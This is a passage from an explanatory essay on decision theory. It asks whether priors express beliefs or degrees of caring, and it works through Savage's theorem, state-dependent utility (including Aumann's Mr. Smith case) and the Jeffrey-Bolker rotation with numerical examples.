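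The objector answered that a blind person can't recognize a sighted person by sight, but the sighted person still sees better. The defender replied that nobody has a God's-eye view, and that we should judge a prediction by how well it uses the available information. If two people call a fair coin flip differently, the one who turns out to be right hasn't reasoned any better.

Another argument was that people do improve their priors. One participant distinguished the prior they were actually using from an ideal one that they thought was better but couldn't always compute. The defender replied that the ideal prior was then the participant's real prior, and the one in use was only a tool for approximating it. This reply preserves the claim that a real prior is never wrong, but it makes it hard to know what anyone's real prior is.

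The objector and the defender were partly talking about different things. The objector is right if exactly one world is real, because a prior that gives that world more weight is closer to the truth, even if no agent can use that standard in advance. If the weights instead measure how much the agent cares about each world, the defender is right, because there is no fact for them to match.

### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

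If priors express how much an agent cares about different possible worlds, it may seem that anyone could choose a comfortable one. A commenter on Dai's post asked why we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything works out as we want. After all, science implies that the world may do horrible things to us, and a different prior might not.

The defence of the caring reading was that this isn't your actual prior, because you also care about worlds where things don't go your way and want to make decisions that improve them. You have the same reason not to change your utility function to give everything infinite utility.

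Suppose someone has $1,000 and could spend it on 1,000 lottery tickets. She gives a total weight of 1 in 10,000 to the worlds where the tickets win her $1 million. By her present weights, the tickets are worth $100, so buying them loses her $900 on average. If she made herself care only about the worlds where she wins, she would buy the tickets. She can foresee this, and by her present weights it is a reason not to make the change.

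The commenter still asked why anyone should worry about difficult worlds when there are infinitely many where things go well by default. Part of the answer is that worlds where every policy does equally well make no difference to a choice between policies. Even if they have 99% of the weight, the choice depends entirely on the other 1%. The lottery is a harder case because the tickets pay only if she buys them, so the worlds where she wins do affect the comparison.

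The commenter also asked why we should favour simple worlds at all. In some worlds people succeed in proportion to how much red paint they have on their skin, and in others the future reliably fails to resemble the past. The defender replied by asking what you would do if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, rather than put all your money into lottery tickets, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds.

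This is a good test of whether a person has a wishful prior, but it can't show that the prior is a caring measure. People might carry on because they still expect to find themselves in a simple world, which is a belief about where they are. The commenter was drawn to a similar view and pointed out that wishing for things had not worked in the past.

The defender's explanation of ordinary wishful thinking is more convincing. Our brains reward us for expecting good things, so we miscalculate what our prior implies, which is a mistake on any of Dai's readings. But this doesn't show that an agent that really had wishful weights from the beginning would be making a mistake. By its own standards, it would be right to spend everything on lottery tickets.

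### Caring about branches in quantum mechanics

Philosophers of physics have discussed a similar idea about the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, the square of a number called its amplitude, and standard quantum mechanics treats this weight as the probability of the result (the Born rule). The puzzle is what a probability could mean if all the results happen.

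In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that someone about to make a measurement needn't be uncertain about anything. She knows she will have several successors, and she should care about them all as her future selves. The probabilities in her decisions then measure how much she cares about each.

In one of Greaves's examples, a person who hates olives decides whether to sign a form before a measurement with two results, "up" and "down". If she signs, her successor who sees "up" has to eat olives and the one who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets any food. Let olives have utility −1, nothing 0 and chocolate 1. If "down" has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign.

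Greaves argues that the agent shouldn't care equally about all her successors, even though they are all real, because the number of branches isn't well defined. It depends on how finely one divides the universe, and no division is uniquely correct. The total weight of the branches with a given result is much more stable across divisions.

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to prove that a rational agent must use the Born weights. Their proof assumes that it doesn't matter how someone carries out a measurement. But one method might produce a single branch for each result, while another produces two branches for "up" and one for "down", and a person who counts branches would treat the two methods differently. Greaves therefore doesn't think the assumption is enough to support the proof by itself. She accepts the Born weights as something close to a basic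 principle of rationality, partly because a systematic alternative is so hard to find.

Greaves's caring measure is more constrained than Dai's, because her agent should use the weights that physics provides, while Dai's may weight worlds according to its own values. Her argument also concerns a person's future selves, so it gives someone who has already seen the result no reason to care about the other branch, and that person could accept the argument and still refuse to pay Omega.

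Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why the physical weight of an Everett branch should affect how much we care about what happens in it. When only one outcome is real, we can ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist. In the Everett picture he certainly exists and feels pain, however small the weight of his branch.

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that surgeons can replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy. He would be much less happy with this than with a small risk to himself, and it wouldn't help to hear that the legless copy was in a branch of very low weight. Greaves suggests that there is "less of" a low-weight successor, though the successor is no less real. Price doesn't see why that should reduce our concern for that successor.

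A second objection is that even a person who cares about every branch may not want to maximize a weighted sum of what happens in them, because that allows small gains for some to outweigh a terrible loss for others. She might prefer a rule that keeps everyone above a minimum. Greaves has answered that sharing goods among different people is different, because the successors are all the same person as the agent. Price replies that decision theory depends only on what the agent cares about when choosing, which can include other people.

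Price's objections also apply to Dai's caring reading, on which all possible worlds are real. Suppose a policy gives 1 unit of utility in worlds with a total weight of 0.999 and −100 in the rest. Its value is 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so it beats doing nothing. The policy probably hurts nobody if only one world is real and the weights are beliefs, but it certainly hurts somebody if all the worlds are real. An agent with a caring measure can say that it cares less about the worlds where the policy does harm, but this is a moral position that others may reject.

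### Belief, concern and betting odds

A prior doesn't necessarily measure how much an agent cares just because evidence and logic don't determine it. One participant in a 2026 discussion argued that we expect the sun to rise because we find certain norms of reasoning compelling, not because we care more about worlds where it does, and that these norms can be subjective without being desires. This seems right as a description of how people form beliefs, and it is a reason to interpret only fixed weights as measures of caring.

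The discussion concerned an argument that probability is the wrong concept for some questions. Its author treats probabilities as betting odds. This works well for rain or inflation, but it can make a probability depend on the bettor's values. The example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability *p*, with a new draw at each waking. Her probability for heads is the *p* at which the two options are equally good.

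Betting on heads is worth 1/2 of a chocolate. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the alternative is worth ½*p* + ½ × 2*p*, which equals 1/2 when *p* is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate again adds nothing, the alternative is worth ½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²), which equals 1/2 when *p* is about 0.38. Both calculations use the same probability for the coin and differ only in how much a repeated experience is worth.

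For such questions, the author would stop asking for probabilities and ask which action leads to a better world by one's own values. That avoids arguments about the word "probability", but the author recognizes that the agent still needs some way to weigh what happens in different possible worlds.

### Another agent's unusual prior

Suppose another buyer gives weight 9/10 to worlds where an untested pump is sound. With the utilities used earlier, buying is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = 6, so she buys. An observer who starts at 1/2 thinks buying is a mistake and tells her that half of the seller's previous pumps were worn. She may well change her mind whatever her weights mean, because even a fixed prior can favour a policy of walking away after hearing such a record.

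If she buys anyway, Dai's readings give the observer different grounds for criticism:

- **Which world is real, or which world she is in:** Her prior concerns a matter of fact and may be far from the truth. The observer can try to correct it with evidence or argument, though he is relying on a prior of his own.
- **Degree of reality:** The two still disagree about a fact, but it is hard to see what observation could settle it.
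- **Caring:** She gives more importance than he does to worlds where the pump is sound despite the seller's record. This is a difference in values, and more facts about pumps needn't remove it.

Even on the caring reading, the observer shouldn't assume that every unusual choice she makes reflects a value. She may have miscalculated, or the 9/10 may be an ordinary opinion she would happily revise. She may also be unsure what she cares about. In the discussion under Dai's post, the defender of the caring reading said that people can learn what their preferences should be by listening to arguments. The observer can therefore argue with her about how much those worlds should matter, as he might about any other value, but he can't prove her weights wrong by testing the pump.

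## How can the same choices fit different priors?

An observer who has only seen the pump buyer buy an untested pump doesn't know her weight, so he can't assume it is 9/10 and argue with her about it. Her choice fits a weight of 9/10 on the pump being sound, with the earlier utilities of 8 for a sound pump and −12 for a worn one, which make buying worth 6. It also fits a weight of 1/2 if a sound pump is worth 14.4 to her and a worn one −2.4, since buying is again worth 6. She could be optimistic about pumps, as in the first case, or have no particular faith in them but badly need one, as in the second.

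The observer can't identify her prior just by watching her make more choices. A well-known theorem appears to guarantee otherwise, but it relies on an assumption that the observer can't test from her choices.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage published the theorem in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent ranks all such acts. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies seven postulates, a probability distribution over states and a utility function over outcomes represent it. The probability distribution is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its scale and origin, so *au* + *b* can replace *u* for any positive *a*, just as Fahrenheit can replace Celsius.

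We can infer an agent's probabilities from the bets she prefers. Suppose she can bet on a flood or on drawing a marked ball from an urn of 100, and either bet pays $100 if she wins. If she prefers the flood bet when 37 balls are marked and the urn bet when 38 are, her probability of a flood is between 0.37 and 0.38. We can then use probabilities to measure her utilities. If a good outcome has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0, an outcome in between has utility 0.7 when she is indifferent between getting it for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the good outcome and a 30% chance of the bad one.

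Two of the postulates are supposed to ensure that bets measure belief. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every event that matters to her choices. P4 requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on a flood than on a fire when the prize is $100, she should make the same choice when the prize is $9.

Savage's proof also uses constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that some of these are impossible. In one of Savage's examples, a man is making an omelette with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. A six-egg omelette is one of the outcomes, so there has to be an act that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for any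 problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes. This removes the need for the impossible act, but the probabilities still come from bets that yield one of the two constant outcomes or the other. Such bets measure belief only if the difference in value between those outcomes is the same in every state.

The prior is unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, argues that Savage's postulates don't imply this assumption and that no choice between Savage's acts can test it. If it is false, the agent has state-dependent utility. For example, a woman whose house would be under water might need $100 much more in a flood than at any other time, so she might prefer to bet on a flood even if she thinks one is unlikely.

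### Trading probability for utility

A farmer has to choose between planting a field and building a levee, without knowing whether the year will be dry or bring a flood. Two prior-utility pairs give the same result:

| | Dry | Flood | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pair: prior** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Planting | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Levee | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Second pair: prior** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
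| Planting | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Levee | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Both pairs describe a farmer who builds the levee. In the first, the farmer thinks a flood is as likely as not. In the second, the farmer thinks a flood is unlikely but would make the levee extremely valuable.

The second pair comes from a general formula. Take any function *g* that gives each state a positive number, and let E[*g*] be its average under the original prior, Σ *p*(*s*) × *g*(*s*). Then define a new prior and a new utility function:

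*p*′(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *g*(*s*) / E[*g*]

*u*′(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) / *g*(*s*)

For an act *f* with outcome *f*(*s*) in state *s*, the new expected utility is

Σ *p*′(*s*) × *u*′(*f*(*s*), *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*) / E[*g*] = EU(*f*) / E[*g*]

because *g*(*s*) cancels in every term. Dividing the expected utility of every act by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the two pairs agree about every choice between acts. In the farmer example, *g* is 1.6 for a dry year and 0.4 for a flood. Its average is 1, which is why even the totals match.

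Setting *g*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*) turns a prior *p* into any other prior *q* that gives every state a positive probability. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that all agents who satisfy Savage's postulates could therefore be described as having the same prior, for example one that treats all states as equally likely. Two farmers who behave differently because one expects a flood and the other doesn't could be described as agreeing on how likely a flood is and differing only in what they value.

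An observer can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state, since this shifts the expected utility of every act by the same amount. The 2 for a levee in a flood therefore means only that the advantage of a levee over planting in a flood is twice the advantage of planting over a levee in a dry year, on the same utility scale. It doesn't mean that a farmer with a levee hopes for a flood.

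The choices still give some information about utility. Suppose the farmer could also buy sandbags, which are worth 1 in a flood under the first pair and 2.5 under the second. Both values are halfway between planting and the levee. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same factor, so it preserves their order and relative spacing. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify what the agent wants within each state that matters to her choices, but leave her beliefs almost entirely unidentified.

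The formula also applies to an updateless agent, because a policy assigns an outcome to every world, which makes it an act in Savage's sense. Suppose an agent pays Omega $100 on tails whenever the prize on heads is more than $100. It may give heads and tails equal weight and value a dollar equally in both worlds, or it may give heads a weight of 1/4 and value a dollar there three times as much as on tails.

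If the weights are beliefs, at most one of these descriptions is correct. It is less clear that there is a fact about which one is correct if the weights are a caring measure, because caring more about a world may be the same attitude as placing a higher value on everything that happens in it.

### Why watching the agent learn doesn't help

The two farmers still make the same choice after seeing the same evidence. Suppose they see a signal that is three times as likely in a dry year as in a flood year. The first farmer's probabilities move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), so planting is now worth 0.75 to him and the levee 0.5. The second farmer's probabilities move from (0.8, 0.2) to (12/13, 1/13), or about (0.92, 0.08), so planting is now worth about 0.58 to him and the levee about 0.38. Both farmers switch to planting, and both value it at exactly one and a half times the levee.

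The same thing happens with any evidence *e*, provided that both pairs use the same likelihoods P(*e* | *s*). By Bayes' rule, the new prior conditional on *e* is proportional to P(*e* | *s*) × *p*(*s*) × *g*(*s*). The first two factors are proportional to *p*(*s* | *e*), so

*p*′(*s* | *e*) = *p*(*s* | *e*) × *g*(*s*) / E[*g* | *e*]

where E[*g* | *e*] is the average of *g* under the updated original prior. This has the same form as the earlier formula for *p*′. Multiplying by *u*′ and summing over the states cancels *g*(*s*) again, so the new expected utility of each act given *e* is the old one divided by E[*g* | *e*]. For the farmers, E[*g* | *e*] is 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.3, and 0.75/1.3 is indeed about 0.58.

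An observer doesn't need to choose a prior to predict how the farmer will react to the signal. The observer only needs to know the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state, which is 0.5 for planting in a dry year and 1 for a levee in a flood under either pair. If the signal has a probability of 0.6 in a dry year and 0.2 in a flood, the products become 0.3 and 0.2, and the farmer plants. Wakker and Zank (1999) prove a general result of this kind in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*. They drop P4 from Savage's postulates, obtain a form of expected utility in which utility can depend on the state, and find that Bayesian updating still works when no prior probabilities are given.

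Karni draws a stronger conclusion from the same proof. He calls a prior identifiable if it is unique without anyone first choosing a particular utility function, and he counts an agent as Bayesian only if its choices reveal such a prior and it updates that prior by Bayes' rule. By this definition, Savage's model is not a model of Bayesian decision making. The definition is demanding, since the farmer might have definite probabilities and update them correctly even if nobody else could work them out. But Karni is right that seeing an agent respond to evidence as Bayes' rule requires doesn't help us tell which of these priors it started with.

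The result depends on the farmer being unable to affect the weather. In their survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Dreze and Rustichini likewise conclude that observable choices don't identify subjective probabilities in "games against nature", where the agent can't influence which state occurs. If the agent can influence the state, its choices may reveal more about its probabilities. When the agent's own acts have probabilities too, the same choices can fit different priors in another way, called the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

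### Mr. Smith's bet

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) illustrates the problem with a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He may think she is as likely to survive as a coin is to land heads, and still prefer to bet $100 on her survival rather than on heads, because winning $100 would mean little to him without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he expects her to live.

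Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out four versions of the case. In all of them, $*x* is worth *x* to Mr. Smith if his wife lives.

| Mr. Smith's reaction if his wife dies | Value of $*x* to him then | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √*x* | Different beliefs for different prizes |
| He renounces worldly things | −*x* | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
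| Nothing matters to him | The same for every *x* | Her death has probability 0 |
| He enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

In the first case, suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of dying, and he can bet either on her death or on an event with probability 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he prefers to bet on the less likely event. If the prize is $9, the two bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death. This reversal violates P4, so an observer could see that something was wrong. The second case violates P3, because Mr. Smith would rather have more money in general but less if his wife dies.

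The last two cases satisfy all of Savage's postulates. In the fourth, Mr. Smith again thinks that his wife has a 1/2 chance of dying. A $100 bet on her survival is worth 50, one on the coin 37.5 and one on her death 25. A man who valued money equally whether his wife lived or died, and gave her a 2/3 chance of surviving, would rank all his bets the same way. Savage's method therefore gives a survival probability of 2/3, and no one could tell from Mr. Smith's bets that this is wrong.

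In the third case, an observer can't even tell from Mr. Smith's choices which events he considers possible. He doesn't care about any bet that pays only if his wife dies, just as he wouldn't if he were certain that she would live. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion is that an agent gives an event a probability above zero if he cares what happens to him when it occurs.

Savage wrote back that the difficulty was serious. He saw his theory as a framework into which he hoped to fit many decision problems, and he was prepared to depart from common sense to make them fit. He would even say that he didn't mind being hanged, as long as it did no harm to his health or reputation, because this way of talking let him consider the danger of hanging within the theory.

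The idea is to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. Savage had already done this in his book with the example of a woman who must buy a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before she knows where a picnic will be held. The better purchase depends on the location, so Savage counts experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, as the outcomes. Mr. Smith's outcome would likewise be "$100 and a living wife" or "$100 and no wife", not just "$100".

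This makes good sense as a description of what people care about, but it doesn't help an observer who needs bets to measure belief, because the more completely we describe an outcome, the fewer states it can occur in. To compare bets on survival and death, the observer has to offer the same prize in both cases, and Mr. Smith can't receive "$100 and a living wife" if his wife has died. Gaifman and Liu note the same problem with the picnic, where a constant act would have to provide the swim both on a beach and at a tennis court.

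### Which prize is worth the same everywhere?

Using an ordinary prize such as money isn't enough to avoid such cases. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows why, using an agent who is unsure of the exchange rate between two currencies. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a version with only two states. Suppose that a crown is worth one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B, and that the agent values money in proportion to the amount.

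One observer offers her bets in dollars. She is indifferent between winning $10 in A and $10 in B, so he concludes that she gives each state a probability of 1/2. Another observer offers her bets in crowns. She is indifferent between 20 crowns in A and 10 crowns in B, because both are worth $20. The second observer assumes that a crown has the same utility in both states, and so concludes that she considers B twice as likely as A, giving B a probability of 2/3.

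The agent's choices satisfy Savage's postulates whether the outcomes are in dollars or crowns. Both observers used a state-independent utility function, but they disagree because one assumed that dollars have the same value in every state and the other assumed that crowns do. Using a fixed basket of goods instead would bring back the original problem, since food and fuel can also be worth more to her in one state than in another. Assuming that utility is state-independent therefore selects a single prior only after someone has decided which outcomes have a constant value.

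### Is the assumption a harmless convention?

All the pairs predict the same choices between acts, so one could pick the most convenient, as geographers measure heights from sea level without supposing that it is the true zero. An observer who only wants to predict whether the farmer will plant, before or after a signal like the one above, can use either pair.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, propose a convention of this kind for economics, but they don't claim that it reveals beliefs. They want to preserve Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will buy at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. The result can fail when utility is state-dependent. Suppose an investor thinks she is equally likely to keep or lose her job, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much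 to her if she lost it. A share gains $3 if she keeps her job and loses $2 if she doesn't, so by her own beliefs it gains $0.50 on average. But the loss counts double because it comes when she has lost her job, so a small holding changes her expected utility in proportion to 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 × 2 = −0.5, and she buys none.

Karni and Schmeidler rescale the utilities so that an extra dollar, starting from the investor's current wealth, is worth 1 in every state. Her probabilities then become 1/3 for keeping her job and 2/3 for losing it. The expected gain is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2, or about −$0.33, and Arrow's result holds again. The drawback is that these probabilities can change with her wealth. If she bought insurance that made an extra dollar equally valuable in both states, both probabilities would return to 1/2, even though she had learned nothing about her job.

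Baccelli (2015) is less willing to accept state-independent utility because it is simple. If the state-dependent and state-independent models predict the same choices, there is nothing to approximate, so the simpler model can't be defended as a good approximation, as false but simple assumptions in economics often are. Economics in general doesn't need the assumption either, since insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health. These are good reasons not to treat the convention as a discovery about the agent, but they aren't objections to using it only for bookkeeping.

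The convention causes harm when somebody wants to know the beliefs themselves. If Mr. Smith were a surgeon, his wife might decide whether to have the operation based on his opinion of her chances. If she inferred that opinion from his bets in the fourth case, she would think he gave her a 2/3 chance when he actually gave her 1/2. In another of Baccelli's examples, an outsider asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert believes one candidate will win, but she dreads this so much that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on that candidate, and anyone who copies her bets will back the wrong one.

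The convention can also lead to wrong predictions when something changes the agent's probabilities directly. Suppose a forecaster whom both farmers trust completely announces an 80% chance of a dry year. The first farmer adopts this probability, so planting is now worth 0.8 and the levee 0.4, and he plants. The second farmer already had a probability of 0.8, so he still builds the levee. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because the announcement is different evidence for each farmer, multiplying the first farmer's odds of a dry year by four and leaving the second's unchanged. An observer who had chosen the wrong pair because it was simpler would predict the wrong act.

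Karni describes a similar danger for contracts. An employer knows how a worker ranks the available options and correctly uses Bayes' rule to predict how new information will change that ranking, but attributes the wrong prior to the worker. The resulting contract does not give the worker a reason to do what the employer intended.

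## What if the agent's own acts also have probabilities?

The farmer had probabilities for a dry year and a flood, but none for planting or building the levee. Savage's framework keeps acts and states apart in this way. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His agent ranks events of every kind, including both "the river floods" and "I build the levee." An observer who knew this whole ranking still couldn't always identify the agent's prior, but far fewer priors would fit the ranking than would fit the agent's choices between acts alone.

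### Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent prefers event A to event B if it would rather learn that A is true than that B is. The value of an event is the agent's expected utility conditional on that event:

V(A) = Σ P(*w* | A) × *u*(*w*)

If A and B can't both happen, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

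The same formula applies to acts. The value of building the levee is the utility the farmer should expect on learning that he will build it. Evidential decision theory evaluates acts this way.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the theory with the refreshing swim that Savage counted as an outcome. The swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. If a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −30 with it, and the chance of cramp is 5%, the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave the theory its axioms, assumed that one can always divide an event further in this way, so the value of every event depends on the agent's beliefs.

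Savage's agent also has to rank strange acts, such as one that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent only combines events with "or", and those events keep the probabilities they already have. Jeffrey saw this as his theory's main advantage, but his agent's ranking contains less information about the prior.

An agent's preferences do contain some information about its probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally good, with value 0, and C has value 1 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" is worth 0.5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" is worth 0.4. An agent that prefers "A or C" to "B or C" therefore considers A less likely than B. One of Bolker's axioms requires this test to give the same answer whichever C the observer uses.

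### Which other pairs fit the ranking?

Suppose P and V represent an agent's ranking of events. Choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and define

P′(A) = P(A) × (*c*V(A) + *d*)

V′(A) = (*a*V(A) + *b*) / (*c*V(A) + *d*)

The new pair represents the same ranking if it meets three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is positive.
- *c*V(A) + *d* is positive for every event A, so that every event keeps a positive probability.
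- *c*V + *d* equals 1 for the event that is certain to happen, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why the order stays the same, subtract the new value of B from the new value of A:

V′(A) − V′(B) = (*ad* − *bc*) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(*c*V(A) + *d*) × (*c*V(B) + *d*)]

Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A has the higher new value exactly when it had the higher old value. Bolker proved that no other pairs represent the ranking if the agent ranks a rich enough set of events. In examples with only a few worlds, other pairs may also represent it.

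The formula is easier to read if the certain event has value 0 under both pairs. Then *b* is 0 and *d* is 1, so P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + *c*V(A)). Apart from the unit of utility, only *c* is left to choose. A positive *c* makes events with positive value more likely and events with negative value less likely, and a negative *c* does the opposite. Events with equal value keep their relative probabilities, and an event with value 0 keeps its probability whatever *c* is.

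This freedom disappears if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If *c* were positive, a bad enough event would make *c*V + *d* negative, and if *c* were negative, a good enough event would. So *c* must be 0, which means that *d* must be 1, the probabilities can't change, and V′ is *a*V + *b*.

A limit on one side is enough to bring the freedom back. In an example based on a comment about the transformation, someone owns a lottery ticket that will pay either $3 or nothing, and can sell it for $1. She thinks she is as likely to sell as to keep it, and that a ticket she keeps has a 1/2 chance of winning. If *m* dollars are worth *m* to her, keeping the ticket is worth 1.5 and selling it 1. Now multiply the probability of each outcome by 1 + *m*, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and change the value of *m* dollars to *m*/(1 + *m*). The new numbers describe a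 cautious person who thinks that a ticket she keeps has a 4/5 chance of winning. Keeping it is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to her, and selling it 0.5. Both descriptions favour keeping the ticket, so an observer could mistake a gambler with accurate beliefs for a cautious person who overestimates her chance of winning.

In this example *m* could grow without limit, while *m*/(1 + *m*) never reaches 1. Broome notes that a utility function with no upper limit therefore needn't mean that anything is extraordinarily desirable. But if utilities have no limit in either direction, no transformation can make them bounded. It is hard to tell from a ranking whether they are unbounded in this way, because although such a ranking has no best or worst event, neither do many bounded rankings.

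In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) thinks there are compelling reasons against unbounded preferences. One is the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game has infinite expected utility. If he is right, an observer should expect several priors to fit the agent's preferences. But Broome had argued ten years earlier that the paradox depends on giving each prize an artificially chosen probability, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow.

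### Two measures instead of a probability and a utility

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov found a simpler way to write the theory. For each world, multiply its probability by its utility:

*q*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) × *u*(*w*)

Let P(A) and Q(A) be the sums of *p* and *q* over the worlds in A. The expected utility of A is the sum of probability times utility, divided by the total probability, so

V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

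If there are finitely many worlds, we can choose the zero and unit of utility so that every *q*(*w*) is positive and they all add up to 1. Q then obeys the same laws as a probability distribution, and the agent's preferences consist of two such distributions. Any mixtures of the form

*p*′ = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*

*q*′ = β*p* + (1 − β)*q*

represent the same ranking, as long as α is greater than β and all the new numbers are positive. For example, let two worlds have *p* = (0.5, 0.5) and *q* = (0.8, 0.2), so their utilities are 1.6 and 0.4. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, the new probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and the new utilities are about 1.23 and 0.57. The better world is still better, but some of its advantage now appears as probability.

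Watching the agent learn doesn't remove this freedom, because after learning B, the agent ranks A against C the same way it originally ranked "A and B" against "C and B".

Abram Demski turned Nesov's version into a picture in *Probability is real and value is complex*, and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow from the origin to the point (P, Q). The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's value, so better events have steeper arrows. If events A and B can't both happen, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B".

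Rotating the whole picture doesn't change which arrows are further anticlockwise, so it doesn't change the ranking. But it changes how far each arrow extends to the right, which is the event's probability. Demski calls this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. We can rotate only until an arrow becomes vertical, because its event would then have probability zero.

### The left path and the right path

Demski's example has two equally likely worlds and two paths. In the left-hand world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the right-hand world, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The agent also thinks it is equally likely to take either path, whichever world it is in. The table shows the effect of rotating the picture 30 degrees anticlockwise, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

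| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand world, go left (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left-hand world, go right (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right-hand world, go left (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right-hand world, go right (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Go left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
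| Go right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The city, for instance, has P = 0.25 and Q = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Rotation changes P to 0.25 × cos 30° − 0.25 × sin 30° = 0.09 and Q to 0.25 × sin 30° + 0.25 × cos 30° = 0.34. The new ratio of Q to P is 3.73. The four new probabilities add up to 0.87, so we divide each by this total, which gives 0.11 for the city.

The agent goes left and ranks all six events in the table in the same order under both descriptions. Each world also keeps its probability of 1/2, because the rotation doesn't change the probability of events that are as good as the certain event. Both worlds and the certain event had an average value of 0 before the rotation.

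The rotation has changed the connection between the worlds and the acts. Before it, going left gave the agent no evidence about which world it was in. Now going left is evidence for the right-hand world. If the agent goes left, the probability of that world is 0.32/0.43, or about 75%. If it goes right, the left-hand world is about 69% likely. The agent still goes left because a 25% chance of the city is now worth so much to it.

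### How this differs from rescaling by state

We changed the farmer's probabilities by multiplying each state's probability by any positive number and dividing its utilities by the same number. We can do this to Demski's worlds too. If the left-hand world has a probability of 0.8 and the right-hand world 0.2, and the path stays independent of the world, the utilities become 0.625 for the city, −0.625 for the bandits, 1.25 for the village and −1.25 for the swamp. Going left still has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, and going right still has one of −0.25.

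But the new description changes the agent's other preferences. The agent used to prefer learning that it would reach the city to learning that it would reach the village, and now the order is reversed. An observer who sees only which path the agent takes can't detect this change, but someone who knew the agent's ranking of all events could reject the new description immediately.

Rotation preserves the whole ranking but allows much less change than rescaling by state. With ten worlds, rescaling leaves nine probabilities to choose freely, while rotation leaves only *c*. No rotation can give Demski's left-hand world a probability of 0.8. The value of *c* is also limited, in this example to between −1 and 1, because otherwise the city or the bandits would have a probability of zero or less. In the picture, this means rotating by less than 45 degrees in either direction.

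### Low probability or low concern?

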